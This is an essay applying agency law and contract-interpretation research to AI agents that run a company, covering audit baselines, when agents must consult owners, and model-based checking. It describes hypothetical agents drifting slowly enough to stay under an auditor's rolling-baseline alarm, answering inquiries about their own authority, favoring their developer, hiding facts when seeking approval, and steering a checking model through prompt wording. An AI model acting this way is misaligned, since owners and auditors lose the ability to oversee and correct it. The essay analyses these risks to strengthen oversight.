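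Owners can be passive while an agent gradually takes on more authority than they gave it. Studniberg's *Revisiting the Self-Authorizing Agent* discusses a Canadian case about this, involving Cook, a sales clerk at the laboratory supplier CanLab. Starting in 1962, Cook ordered platinum from a refiner in CanLab's name, supposedly for a customer called Giles, who did not exist. Cook took the platinum, sold it back to the refiner as scrap under Giles's name and kept the money.

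In 1966 the refiner became concerned about the timing of the payments and contacted CanLab, which referred it to Cook. Cook suggested writing to CanLab's controller, then intercepted the letter and answered it himself. Two years later, someone more senior at the refiner inquired, and that question also went to Cook. By the time CanLab discovered the fraud, the refiner had paid "Giles" more than $800,000.

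The Supreme Court of Canada held that the refiner bore the loss up to the 1966 inquiry, because until then only Cook had vouched for his own authority. CanLab then vouched for Cook by referring the refiner to him, so CanLab bore the loss from that point on.

An AI-run organization could easily repeat CanLab's mistake. If an outsider, or one of the owners, writes to the importer to ask whether the agents may buy that much computing, an agent will probably read the message and reply. The reply will look like it comes from the company, but it will add nothing to what the agents have already claimed. Anyone asking about the agents' authority needs a way to reach the owners without going through the agents.

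Courts are generally reluctant to let an agent create authority by claiming it. The agency scholar Gerald Fridman called the idea that an agent could widen his authority by his own acts "startling and disquieting". Studniberg reports that silence usually counts against a principal only if the principal had a duty to speak. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), Britain's House of Lords accepted that an agent can appear to have authority because the principal has gone along with and honored a series of similar deals. It found such apparent authority hard to imagine for a single transaction.

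These rules mostly decide whether an outsider can hold the principal to a deal, which is a separate question from whether the agent was faithful. If the importer has paid 18 monthly invoices for computing that its agents ordered from their developer, the developer may be entitled to expect payment for the nineteenth. The owners could owe the money and still have good reason to complain about the order. The developer's claim would be weaker if it knew, or should have known, that the agents had exceeded their authority.

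### Frozen and rolling baselines

An auditor who uses past conduct as the baseline has to decide which past conduct to use. A frozen baseline is the organization's practice on a fixed date, ideally one on which the owners reviewed it. A rolling baseline is its recent practice, such as the average over the last six months. A rolling baseline conveniently adjusts to changes in the business, but it also adjusts to gradual drift in the organization's conduct, which the auditor may then miss.

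Suppose the company kept messages for 120 days when the owners reviewed its records and approved. In one version, the agents cut the retention period to 30 days the next month and leave it there. In the other, they cut it by five days a month, reaching 30 days after 18 months. The table shows how many days the company falls short of each baseline.

| Month after the review | Sudden cut, frozen baseline | Sudden cut, rolling baseline | Gradual cut, frozen baseline | Gradual cut, rolling baseline |
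|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 90 | 0 | 35 | 17.5 |
| 18 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 17.5 |

Measured against the rolling baseline, the sudden cut shows up as a shortfall at first, but from the seventh month the baseline contains only the new practice and the shortfall disappears. Under the gradual cut, the shortfall against the rolling baseline never exceeds 17.5 days. An auditor who investigates any shortfall of more than 20 days would therefore never investigate the gradual cut using the rolling baseline, but would do so in the fifth month using the frozen one.

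In general, if the agents shorten the period by d days a month and the baseline averages the previous w months, the shortfall settles at

d × (w + 1) / 2

With d = 5 and w = 6, that is 17.5 days. A longer average helps, since w = 12 gives 32.5 days, but the agents could then avoid the alarm by moving more slowly. Agents would produce the same pattern without intending to if they used last month's practice as their guide and reduced it slightly to save on storage.

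A frozen baseline has the opposite weakness, because it goes out of date. If the company's message traffic grew tenfold, keeping 120 days of messages might cost ten times as much, and the owners themselves might prefer 60 days. A shortfall from a frozen baseline is therefore a reason to look for an explanation before calling the change drift. (With noisier figures than a retention period, the auditor would first need a statistical test to tell a change from chance.)

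The owners can avoid most of both problems by changing the baseline only when they review the practice again. Their silence between reviews would not change it, even if the agents had mentioned the new conduct in a report. This is stricter than the Code, which lets a party accept conduct by not objecting. The Code's rule suits companies that watch each other's performance because their own money depends on it, but the importer's owners hired agents so that they would not have to watch the work.

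Reviews can still fail if each one covers only the latest change. Suppose owners approve a cut from 120 days to 115, then from 115 to 110, and so on down to 30. They have knowingly accepted all 18 cuts, but nobody asked them whether they wanted to go from 120 days to 30. Each review should therefore show the practice at the first review as well as at the previous one.

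## An agent's duty to ask before acting

A review every few months doesn't help agents who must decide this afternoon whether they may go ahead or must ask the owners first. Under American agency law, that depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

### What an agent may take for granted

Under § 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, 2025), an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as well as whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Both kinds of authority depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal "when the agent determines how to act".

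A driver hired to take a package across the country may therefore buy gasoline at the principal's expense. An agent hired to buy first-edition books may sign a contract for them, but has no authority to accept a clause, added by the seller, that takes away the buyer's right to a trial over an old and unrelated wrong. Similarly, the importer's agents may accept ordinary terms when they order computing, but they would need the owners' approval to accept a term that let the supplier publish the company's emails.

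If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the agent should interpret it as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and the duty of loyalty. The tailored baseline comes before the general one. Suppose the importer's owners mark nearly every email "urgent". An outsider might take the word as permission to pay for air freight, but the agents know the owners don't mean that.

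DeMott (2015), who was the Restatement's lead drafter, stresses in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent must interpret instructions according to the principal's present wishes. DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal. Some other fiduciaries are substitutes, who do what they judge best for the person they serve. If the importer's agents believe that the company would do better with one large customer than with fifty small ones, they can recommend the change. But they can't make it themselves if they know that the owners like having many customers.

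### When circumstances change

An instruction may not cover what happens after the principal gives it. In a 2014 chapter on how agents should interpret instructions, DeMott considers an agent whose principal has said "Buy no more horses." Then one of the horses dies, or somebody offers the agent a horse very cheaply.

If the principal stopped buying because her stable was full, she would probably want to replace the dead horse, but she would have no room for the cheap one. If she stopped because prices were too high, she may want the cheap horse. The agent can't tell her reason from a four-word instruction. The change in circumstances is a reason to ask her, but it doesn't cancel the instruction.

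The importer's minimum margin could cause the same problem. Suppose a wholesaler near the closed port offers to buy the prawns today at a 4 percent margin. The owners forbade any sale below 12 percent, but they were probably thinking of stock that would still be good next week. The agents have a strong case for asking the owners to allow the sale, but a much weaker one for going ahead without an answer.

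DeMott's other example is a patrol that comes across an unguarded enemy general. The patrol's commander may know of a reason not to capture him, even though it looks like an obvious gain. Perhaps the general is about to change sides. AI agents may have read every document the company has, so they could easily forget that its owners may know something they do not. The importer's owners might have agreed over dinner to sell the business, in which case they would not want a new three-year contract on any terms.

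DeMott also holds that an agent may not use gaps in its instructions for its own benefit. The importer's agents may sometimes act when they are fairly sure that the owners would prefer trucks to a ship, but they should ask before making a purchase that favors their own developer, even if they are fairly sure that the owners wouldn't mind. Predicting that the owners would consent is not enough, because consent to self-interested conduct must cover a specific act, or a type of act that the principal can reasonably expect, and the agent must first disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgment.

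### Agents that could not ask

Sometimes an agent has to act before it can get an answer. In such cases, the English law doctrine of agency of necessity can give a person authority that nobody granted.

In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), the railway agreed to carry a grower's tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London, by ship to Weymouth and then by train. Bad weather held up the ship for three days, as LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* recounts, and a strike then delayed the unloading. Some of the tomatoes had begun to rot, and the railway sold the tomatoes locally without contacting the grower. It had to pay him damages because it could have asked for instructions when the ship reached Weymouth. The sale may have been sensible, but the grower was entitled to decide whether to sell.

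The conditions are clearest in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990), known as the *Choko Star* after the ship. The ship ran aground in Argentina's River Paraná in May 1986 with a cargo of soya beans and sunseeds. Three days later, her master signed a contract with European salvors for both the ship and the cargo. The salvors refloated her, but the cargo's owners complained that the salvors had no men or equipment in Argentina and that local tugs should have done the job. The owners accepted that they owed the salvors something, but denied that the master could bind them to a contract.

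Both sides agreed that a master can bind the cargo's owners in an emergency if four conditions hold:

1. Salvage assistance is necessary.
2. It is not reasonably practicable to communicate with the cargo's owners or to obtain their instructions.
3. The master acts in good faith in the interests of the cargo.
4. The particular contract is a reasonable one to make.

The salvors argued that a reasonable contract was enough, even if the master had plenty of time to ask the cargo owners. The court disagreed and held that the owners were bound only if a true emergency met all four conditions. Lord Justice Parker imagined two cargo owners whom the master could easily have reached and who both knew of experienced local salvors offering good terms. Neither, he reasoned, would have agreed beforehand that the master need not consult them.

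The court did not decide whether the master could have reached the owners. It also acknowledged that it might be better to give masters wider authority, as the 1989 international convention on salvage does. English law now gives them that authority. Wider authority suits salvage, where one ship may carry goods for hundreds of owners and an hour's delay may sink it, but it is less suitable for a company with two owners who can both be reached by phone.

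The second condition is much older than the *Choko Star*. In an 1853 case, a master pledged his cargo as security for a loan to repair his ship in Sweden. The repairs took so long that he could have written to the cargo's owner in England, so he had no authority to pledge it. Ten years later, in a case about a cargo from the *Hamburg*, Lord Kingsdown asked whether the master could expect an answer "within a time not inconvenient". He said a master would plainly have to ask if the cargo belonged to one known person who lived nearby, messages were quick and reliable, the goods would keep, and the sum was large. If all of these were reversed, the master would have no duty to ask, and cases in between would depend on their facts.

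Being unable to reach the principal doesn't by itself justify acting without asking. In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd*, decided in 1924, London dealers held furs for a buyer they couldn't reach because of the First World War. They sold the furs to others and claimed to have acted from necessity. But the furs were rising in value and the buyer was willing to wait for them. The judge found that the dealers had not acted in good faith in the buyer's interests and ruled against them.

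### Champagne in wartime

An American court was more generous to a company cut off by the Second World War. In the Second Circuit's *G. H. Mumm Champagne v. Eastern Wine Corp* (1944), a French champagne maker had given an American company the sole right to import its wine into the eastern United States. Their contract required the importer to report any suspected trademark infringement, recommend a response and wait for instructions. The French company was to bring any suit at its own expense. In 1941, a New York winemaker adopted a label with a diagonal red stripe much like Mumm's. France was under German occupation, so the importer could not get instructions.

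Judge Learned Hand let the importer sue in the French company's name. He accepted that the importer would have had no such right in peacetime, and that the contract might not have made it an agent. But he thought the two companies had meant somebody to protect the trademark whatever happened, and would have wanted the nearest equivalent when the means they had chosen became impossible.

Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* uses the case to illustrate the American emergency rule. If something unforeseen happens and the agent cannot practicably find out what the principal wants, it may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. The importer's lawsuit fit the rule easily because an injunction would protect both companies, the importer had to pay for the suit initially, and it could have sued on its own behalf. If it had given up the trademark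 in exchange for a payment to itself, the French company's silence would not have excused it.

### Owners who hear and do not answer

More often, a message arrives and nobody replies. An example is the House of Lords case *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981). The *Winson*, a ship carrying wheat to India, ran onto a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975. Salvors took about 15,400 tonnes of the wheat to Manila and stored it in another ship and a warehouse, because it would have spoiled in the open. The wheat's owner knew this and gave no instructions for weeks. Afterward, it refused to pay $110,982 of the storage costs.

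The House of Lords made the owner repay the salvors. Lord Diplock distinguished between two claims that can arise from an emergency. If the salvors had signed the warehouse contract in the owner's name and the warehouse had sued the owner directly, the salvors might have had to show that they couldn't reach the owner. But they had signed in their own name and were only claiming back what they had spent looking after someone else's goods. For that claim, it was enough that the owner knew about the situation and gave no instructions. Later, in the Court of Appeal's *ENE 1 Kos Ltd v Petroleo Brasileiro SA* (2010), Lord Justice Longmore described the principle as covering an owner who gives no instructions "for whatever reason", which would include an owner with too many messages to read.

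The difference between preserving property and committing its owner to something new helps in judging what the importer's agents do while the port is closed. If they ask what to do with the containers and get no answer, they can reasonably keep paying for refrigeration. The owners' silence is a much weaker excuse for hiring a $200,000 convoy of trucks, and no excuse for using the emergency to sign a long contract with the developer.

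### Instant messages, slow owners

A ship's master in 1853 had to wait for the mail, whereas an AI agent can send a message in less than a second. Even so, Vollans argues in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* that the main obstacle to relying on agency of necessity today is how strictly courts decide whether the action was necessary, rather than better communication.

An AI-run organization may still be unable to get instructions in time, because its owners can answer only so many questions. The second condition in the *Choko Star* covers obtaining instructions as well as sending a message, and Lord Kingsdown asked how long the answer would take. If the importer's agents ask about 5 percent of their 3,000 daily decisions, the owners receive 150 questions a day, which take ten hours to answer at four minutes each. If one owner answers them in order, and 80 questions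 about prawns and couriers are ahead of the one about the port, she will not reach it for more than five hours.

The agents would have caused most of that delay, so it should not excuse them. An auditor could expect the agents to put the urgent question first and try the telephone before relying on the owners' silence. If there was talk of a strike a week before the port closed, they could also have asked then, while the prawns were still safely frozen, how much to spend on rescuing a stranded cargo.

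### When asking is worth it

Rasmusen (1995), in *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation*, models agents who sign contracts that their principals don't want. The total cost includes the expected loss from mistakes (the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it causes) and the cost of preventing them. Spending more on prevention is worthwhile until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss. Rasmusen adds that when a seller checks a deal with the principal, the trouble to the principal reduces the value of having an agent.

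Asking the owners is a form of prevention. For a routine question, the agents only had to compare the expected loss from a wrong guess, p × L, with the cost of asking, q. In an emergency, they must also count the wait. If waiting costs s an hour and an answer takes t hours, they should ask when

p × L > q + s × t

Suppose the importer's agents want to move the cargo out by road. They estimate a 15 percent chance that this is the wrong choice for the owners, and a wrong choice would cost $40,000, so avoiding that risk is worth $6,000. A question costs $500 of the owners' time, and the cargo loses $1,000 in value for every hour of waiting. If an answer takes three hours, asking costs $3,500 and the agents should ask. If it takes six hours, asking costs $6,500 and they should act. The two options are equal at five and a half hours.

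The calculation assumes the owners' answer will be right. If the owners know little about trucks and ports, asking might only cut the chance of a mistake from 15 percent to 5 percent. Asking would then be worth $4,000, and the agents should wait no more than three and a half hours.

Cheap protective measures let the agents wait longer for an answer. If they can rent a generator for $1,000 and reduce spoilage to $250 an hour, it is worth waiting up to 18 hours. The agents should therefore look for such measures before concluding that they have no time to ask.

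The agents also won't know exactly how long an answer will take. Suppose the owners are equally likely to reply in two hours or in ten. The agents can set a deadline.

| What the agents do | Cost of asking and waiting | Expected loss from a wrong guess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Ask and wait, however long it takes | $6,500 | $0 | $6,500 |
| Ask, and act after two hours if there is no answer | $2,500 | $3,000 | $5,500 |

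Asking with a deadline costs the least of the three, although the average reply takes six hours. After two hours of silence, the agents know that an answer is eight hours away and that waiting for it would cost more than the answer is worth. They would also have tried to reach the owners, which Lord Kingsdown thought was the least a master should do when he could expect a timely answer.

Courts have made similar comparisons without using algebra. In *Crossan v New York*, an American dispute about horses sent by rail, the court observed that the owner was absent, contacting him might take time and money, and someone would have to pay for the horses' keep.

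### The agents supply the numbers

The calculation's weak point is that the agents supply most of the numbers. If they put the chance of a wrong guess at 8 percent instead of 15, avoiding the mistake is worth only $3,200, and they can act without asking even when an answer would take three hours. Nobody could easily show that 8 percent was wrong, because the port may close only once. The agents could honestly believe the lower figure, since an agent that prefers one option may find it hard to imagine why the owners would want another.

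People outside the organization can check some of the numbers. A surveyor can estimate how fast the cargo is spoiling, and the owners' past emails show how long they take to reply. The owners can also require the agents to ask before making any commitment above a certain sum, unless waiting would cause serious damage.

The chance of a wrong guess is harder to check, but the agents could record their estimate of it before each decision. An auditor could later ask the owners how they would have decided a sample of these cases, without revealing the agents' choices or the outcomes. If the agents had estimated an 8 percent chance of error in each of 200 cases, about 16 disagreements would be normal. If the owners disagreed in 30, the agents would be asking too rarely. Even this test depends on the owners being able to disregard what they already know about the outcomes.

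An agent's failure to ask can be evidence about its faithfulness. Suppose the agents running a company have two weeks to accept a three-year computing contract from their developer. The contract could leave the company dependent on one supplier. Asking the owners would cost $500, and waiting for their answer would add no further cost. If the agents sign without asking, the cost of asking doesn't explain why. They may have overlooked the question or thought the owners had delegated such choices. They may also have expected the owners to refuse.

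An auditor can't tell from a single omission which of these explanations is right, but can compare it with the agents' other questions. Their silence about the developer's contract is much more informative if they asked about nine of the ten other long contracts they signed that year than if they rarely ask about anything. An auditor also needs to separate authority from motive. In the *Choko Star*, the cargo's owners didn't have to prove that the master had meant them any harm, because he had no authority to sign for them if he could practicably have asked and didn't.

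Asking the owners doesn't prove good faith either. The agents might write, "Our computing contract is about to expire. May we renew it to avoid an interruption?" Most owners would say yes without learning that another supplier had made an equal offer, or that the current one had developed the model the agents run on. By DeMott's standard, their approval would not count as consent, because the agents had left out the facts most likely to change the answer.

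## Experiments on recovering terms the parties left out

Agents deciding whether to ask their principals need some idea of how likely their best guess is to be wrong. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which Arbel and Hoffman had people and language models work out what was in clauses removed from real contracts.

A court that fills a gap almost never learns whether it guessed right. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argued that no experiment could show that a model interprets legal texts correctly, because legal meaning has no accessible "ground truth". Researchers can avoid part of this problem by hiding a clause, since they know what the parties wrote. Developers train language models in a similar way, by having them predict hidden words in a text.

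### The cancelled show

One of the contracts was between a talent agency and a rapper who was about to tour Europe for a fee of $40,000 a show. Arbel and Hoffman invented a dispute in which the performer slips and falls shortly before a concert and has to cancel. They gave readers the contract without the clause on cancelled shows and asked whether the agency was still entitled to its commission. Readers chose among four answers:

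- No, because without a show there is no fee to take a commission from.
- No, because a medical emergency cancels everyone's duty to pay.
- Yes, in full, because the agency had brokered the deal.
- Yes, but only in part.

The third answer was correct because the hidden clause gave the agency its commission whatever the reason for the cancellation, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Two sentences in the visible text were clues to this. One counted the agency's job as done once it had arranged the booking, and the other preserved its right to commission after a cancellation, without giving an amount.

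Readers who answered correctly got a second question, about when the agency would *lose* its commission. This tested whether they had recovered the clause's exception as well as its main rule.

The other two contracts worked the same way. In one, an injured worker hires a law firm and the next day accepts a $60,000 settlement without telling the firm. The hidden clause entitled the firm to its full percentage. In the other, a tea company tells its bottle supplier it expects to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for bottles it had made because of a forecast.

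Arbel and Hoffman tested 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. They also tested six leading language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and ran each 20 times. Random guessing would get 25 percent of the main questions right. The public got 55 percent, the students slightly more, the lawyers and judges 59 percent, and the models 88 percent. The differences among the three human groups were not statistically significant.

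Answering both questions correctly was much harder. About 26 percent of people and 54 percent of model runs did so, compared with about 6 percent expected from guessing.

The models did worst on the bottles. In 84 of 120 runs, they correctly answered that the tea company had to pay, but they never got the price right. The hidden clause let the supplier charge either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. In 81 runs, the models chose the contract price instead, probably because it was prominent in the contract's first section. People did far better on this question. At the closed port, the importer's agents could similarly predict correctly that the owners want to save the cargo, but take the spending limit from an unrelated instruction.

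### How much the contract helped

A reader who knows how such deals usually go could do well on this test without using the contract. To measure this, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the contract's title and the dispute. In a separate check, they rewrote each contract to favor the other side.

| What the models read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The original contract, without the hidden clause | 88% |
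| No contract, only its title and the dispute | 68% |
| A contract rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |

Without seeing the contract, the models scored 43 points above chance, and reading it added another 20. That fits the researchers' estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the contract's wording.

Results differed greatly between the contracts, which the averages don't show. For the law firm's fee and the bottles, the models did as well without the contract as with it. For the cancelled show, they barely beat chance without the contract, while the leading models scored above 90 percent with it. Members of the public who had the same text scored only 32 percent, so most of them missed clues in it.

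When the rewritten contracts pointed the other way, the models changed their predictions too little. Arbel and Hoffman call them "excessively obstinate".

### Principals who want something unusual

Three contracts are a small sample, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts, most filed with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission in 2026. The models recovered 87 percent of the hidden clauses. They are unlikely to have memorized them, because 112 of the contracts were filed after two of the models had finished training, and those two models did as well on those contracts as on the other seven.

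Accuracy depended heavily on how standard the document was. It was 98 percent for promissory notes but only 76 percent for employment agreements and 61 percent for promises to cover another party's losses. When the hidden clause matched the usual legal or market default, the models were right 93.6 percent of the time. When it departed from the default, they were right 59.8 percent of the time. (Another model decided which clauses were usual, so these two figures are only approximate.)

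Together with the overall result, these figures imply that about 97 of the clauses were usual and about 22 were unusual. A reader who always chose the default would therefore have scored about 82 percent, which is a harder baseline for the models' 87 percent than chance. The models got right about 13 unusual clauses that this reader would have missed, and got wrong about 6 usual ones that the reader would have gotten right.

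The same comparison applies to a baseline for AI agents. Let s be the share of principals who want the usual thing. A majoritarian default is right for a share s of them. If the experiment's accuracy carried over, predictions based on each principal's own documents would be right for

0.936s + 0.598(1 − s)

Following the default and predicting what an owner wants work equally well when s, the share of owners who want the same thing, is about 0.90. The agents would do better to follow the default when the share is higher and to predict when it is lower.

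Prediction is still least reliable for owners with unusual wishes, who need it most. Suppose the importer's owners want to keep their agents' messages permanently, while most companies delete theirs after a year. The default would always be wrong for these owners, and a prediction would be wrong about 40 percent of the time. If a wrong guess cost $10,000, it would be worth spending up to about $4,000 to ask them, but only about $640 to ask owners with ordinary wishes.

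The agents may not know which kind of owners they have. Arbel and Hoffman tried to identify in advance the disputes that models would get wrong if they hadn't read the contract. This worked once, failed once and produced no reliable gain overall. In a further set of 145 agreements with yes-or-no questions, they could identify such disputes afterward. Showing the models the contract raised their accuracy on these hard disputes from 26 to 49 percent. The contract corrected much of the models' false expectation, but they were still no more accurate than random guessing.

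### Six models, fewer than two opinions

The six models tended to fail on the same contracts, which limits the value of asking several models and trusting the answer they agree on. All six missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a common default. One let a company pass its license on to anybody without the licensor's consent. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer.

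Arbel and Hoffman calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors. It would be 0 if one model's mistakes were unrelated to another's and 1 if they always failed together. The average was 0.54. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as that of n correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The six models are worth about 1.6 independent judges (6/3.7). Even a very large panel with the same correlation would be worth fewer than two.

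This matters for anyone who uses one model to check another. Suppose the importer's agents misjudge the owners' wishes in 12.6 percent of gaps, the models' error rate on the 119 contracts, and an auditor checks them with a different model that is equally accurate. If the two models' errors were independent, the auditor's model would also be wrong in 12.6 percent of the cases that the agents got wrong. With a correlation of 0.54, it would be wrong in

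0.126 + 0.54 × (1 − 0.126)

or about 60 percent of them. Often the two would make the same mistake, and the auditor would take their agreement as confirmation.

Agreement among the models is still some evidence that they are right, because all six were right on 87 of the 119 contracts. But a less accurate reader who makes different mistakes can be a better check than a second model. People were less accurate than the models overall, yet many of them would have caught the error about the price of the bottles.

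### Hidden terms and missing terms

The parties had agreed on each hidden clause, so it may have shaped the rest of the contract. Parties who accept a risk in one clause usually want something for it in another. Where the parties never considered an issue, the other terms may contain no such evidence. The importer's owners set their minimum margin and borrowing limit without thinking about closed ports, so those figures don't reflect how much they would pay to rescue a cargo.

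Arbel and Hoffman think the difference could also work the other way, because parties tend to write down what isn't obvious. That would make hidden clauses harder to predict than terms the parties never bothered to write. But models have been trained on many written clauses of each kind, and the gaps that reach a court may more often involve surprises or disagreements. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

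The multiple-choice format also made the task easier than filling a real gap, where nobody supplies four answers of which one is correct. With the 145 agreements, the models also had to write the missing clause themselves. A grading model marked 53 percent of these clauses correct when the models had seen only the dispute, and 61 percent when they had also seen the contract. The listed answers may therefore account for some of the 88 percent in the main experiment.

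Evidence on real contractual silence is scarce. Arbel and Hoffman cite a 2010 field experiment by Yair Listokin, who estimated that buyers valued a contract's silence about as much as the warranties that the Uniform Commercial Code supplies by default. This supports reading silence as acceptance of the default, at least where people have a rough idea of what they will get.

Silence can also persist when the default becomes doubtful. In *The Sound of Silence*, Choi, Gulati and Ball studied whether 3,642 public merger agreements from 2010 to 2025 let a buyer sue over a seller's statement that the buyer already knew was false. In 2018, Delaware's highest court cast doubt on the state's default on this question. Prominent commentators urged lawyers to write an express clause, but the share of silent agreements rose to 72 percent. Terms recovered from the agreements that addressed the question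 could be a poor guide to what the silent parties wanted, because the two groups may have had different reasons for their choices.

Missing terms are also harder to recover when AI agents write the documents. Arbel and Hoffman point out that a contract reveals its parties' wishes because people bargained over it, which may not be true of contracts that agents draft. After a few years, agents would have written most of the importer's contracts, policies and emails. A model that read them all to learn what the owners wanted might mostly learn what the agents usually do. An auditor should rely on what the owners wrote themselves, even if it is only a page of instructions and some old emails.

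### People overestimate how many others agree

People are also unreliable at judging what the owners meant or what most owners would want, and they tend not to notice when they are wrong. An auditor who asks people because models might share each other's mistakes would still face this problem.

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, gave two insurance disputes to 120 members of the public and 64 judges. In one, workers fall ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the question is whether "pollution" caused the harm. In the other, shock from a ski lodge's rock blasting damages a neighbor's house, and the question is whether this was "earth movement". Participants also estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

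Among members of the public, 45 percent answered yes to the pollution question, 42 percent answered no and the rest were undecided. Yet those who answered yes thought on average that about 61 percent of people would agree with them, and those who answered no thought 63 percent would. The results were much the same whether a yes meant that the insurer had to pay or that it did not, so a wish to help one side doesn't explain them.

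Judges made the same kind of error. On earth movement, 71 percent of them answered no, and they estimated correctly that a little over 70 percent of judges would agree. But the 23 percent who answered yes also thought that 71 percent would agree with them. Warning people about the bias may not help much. In an earlier experiment by the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement, which Solan and colleagues describe, people still showed the bias after being told about it.

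Each of the importer's owners could therefore sign "invest it as you see fit" sincerely believing that the other reads it as she does. An auditor who imagines what most owners would want could be just as wrong about them. Solan and colleagues conclude that disagreement among judges is better evidence of ambiguity than any judge's confidence. By the same reasoning, an auditor should question the two owners separately. If their answers differ, there may have been no single wish for the agents to follow, however certain each owner is.

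### The dispute over models as interpreters

Some American judges already consult language models about the meaning of words. Judge Kevin Newsom asked one for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case about a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) summarizes the argument in favor, which is that a model may approximate a "majoritarian" reading more accurately, cheaply and consistently than a judge with a dictionary.

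In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this by putting 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models, with the question worded in nine ways. Some wordings differed only slightly, such as asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", while others asked whether the model agreed that the customer was *not* covered. Slight changes could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people in an earlier study.

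Another legal scholar, Jonathan Choi, had models answer 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found that the wording affected their answers considerably. Arbel and Hoffman reanalyzed his figures for one model, GPT-4.1. By their count, its answer changed in at most 3 percent of the paraphrases for two of the questions and in 2 to 9 percent for a third. On the other two, its answers were close to a coin toss. They note that all five questions came from hard, contested cases. That is a fair defense of using models for routine gaps, but for the difficult gaps, where an auditor would most want help, a model's answer could depend on how the question was phrased.

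Their second reply is that people vary too. When Choi asked questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer. The answers of the three models he tested were 20 to 24 points from it. A model therefore seems about as good as one randomly chosen person at judging ordinary meaning, but a survey of a hundred people would be much better than either.

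Third, Arbel and Hoffman object that Choi measured the probability of the first word of a model's answer, which often differs from what the model goes on to write. Purushothama and colleagues used a similar measure, but they compared it with the models' written answers and found the probability measure more robust for their purpose, so the objection applies less to their results.

The two sides are partly testing different abilities. The critics mostly test whether models know how ordinary people understand a word, while the masking experiments test whether models can recover what two particular parties agreed. A model could be poor at the first and good at the second, since a contract supplies context that a single word lacks. Grimmelmann and colleagues think models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. The masking experiments don't refute that for gaps where the parties had agreed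 on nothing, because there is still no ground truth for those gaps.

The sensitivity to wording is a practical problem for the importer because its agents would write the questions. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) showed that small changes to a prompt can steer a model toward the answer its user already favors. Agents that preferred the developer's computing could word the question so that the model chose it, then cite the model's answer as evidence of what the owners wanted.

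Arbel and Hoffman propose that anyone who relies on a model's prediction in a lawsuit should disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, so that the other side can run its own query. The importer has no opposing side internally, so the auditor would have to rephrase the question and see whether the answer changes.

They also suggest that parties name a model in the contract and test the contract on it before signing. The importer's owners could do the same with their instructions. They would see how the model fills likely gaps, such as how long to keep messages, and could correct any answer they disliked. Their silence about the remaining answers would then be better evidence of what they want, though not conclusive, because one owner might dislike an answer but say nothing to avoid an argument with the other.

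## What AI agents are told to do about missing instructions, and what they do

In Arbel and Hoffman's experiments, the researchers had found the gap and turned it into a question. A working agent has to notice gaps itself, then decide whether to ask, guess or wait. The model's developer gives it general rules for this, and the company that builds a product around the model usually adds more.

### The developers' rules

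Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, since no list of rules could cover every case. When the instructions from a company deploying Claude don't address a situation, Anthropic wants Claude to lean toward being helpful within the spirit of those instructions. Anthropic also wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when something is truly ambiguous.

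On long tasks, an agent that stops to wait for a person can waste hours, so Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question and keep working in the meantime, or make a choice that is easy to see and to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. This provision uses the hypothetical bargain only to rule actions out. Claude must not act if the importer's owners would have refused, but the provision doesn't authorize an action merely because they would probably have agreed.

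OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it reorganized on October 29, 2026, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should shape a model's view of what people want. OpenAI also added a default that models follow relevant social norms.

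In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it wants agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. One danger it had in mind was that an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files.

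In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older provisions are probably still a fair guide. The closed port is a hard case, and he also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in such cases.

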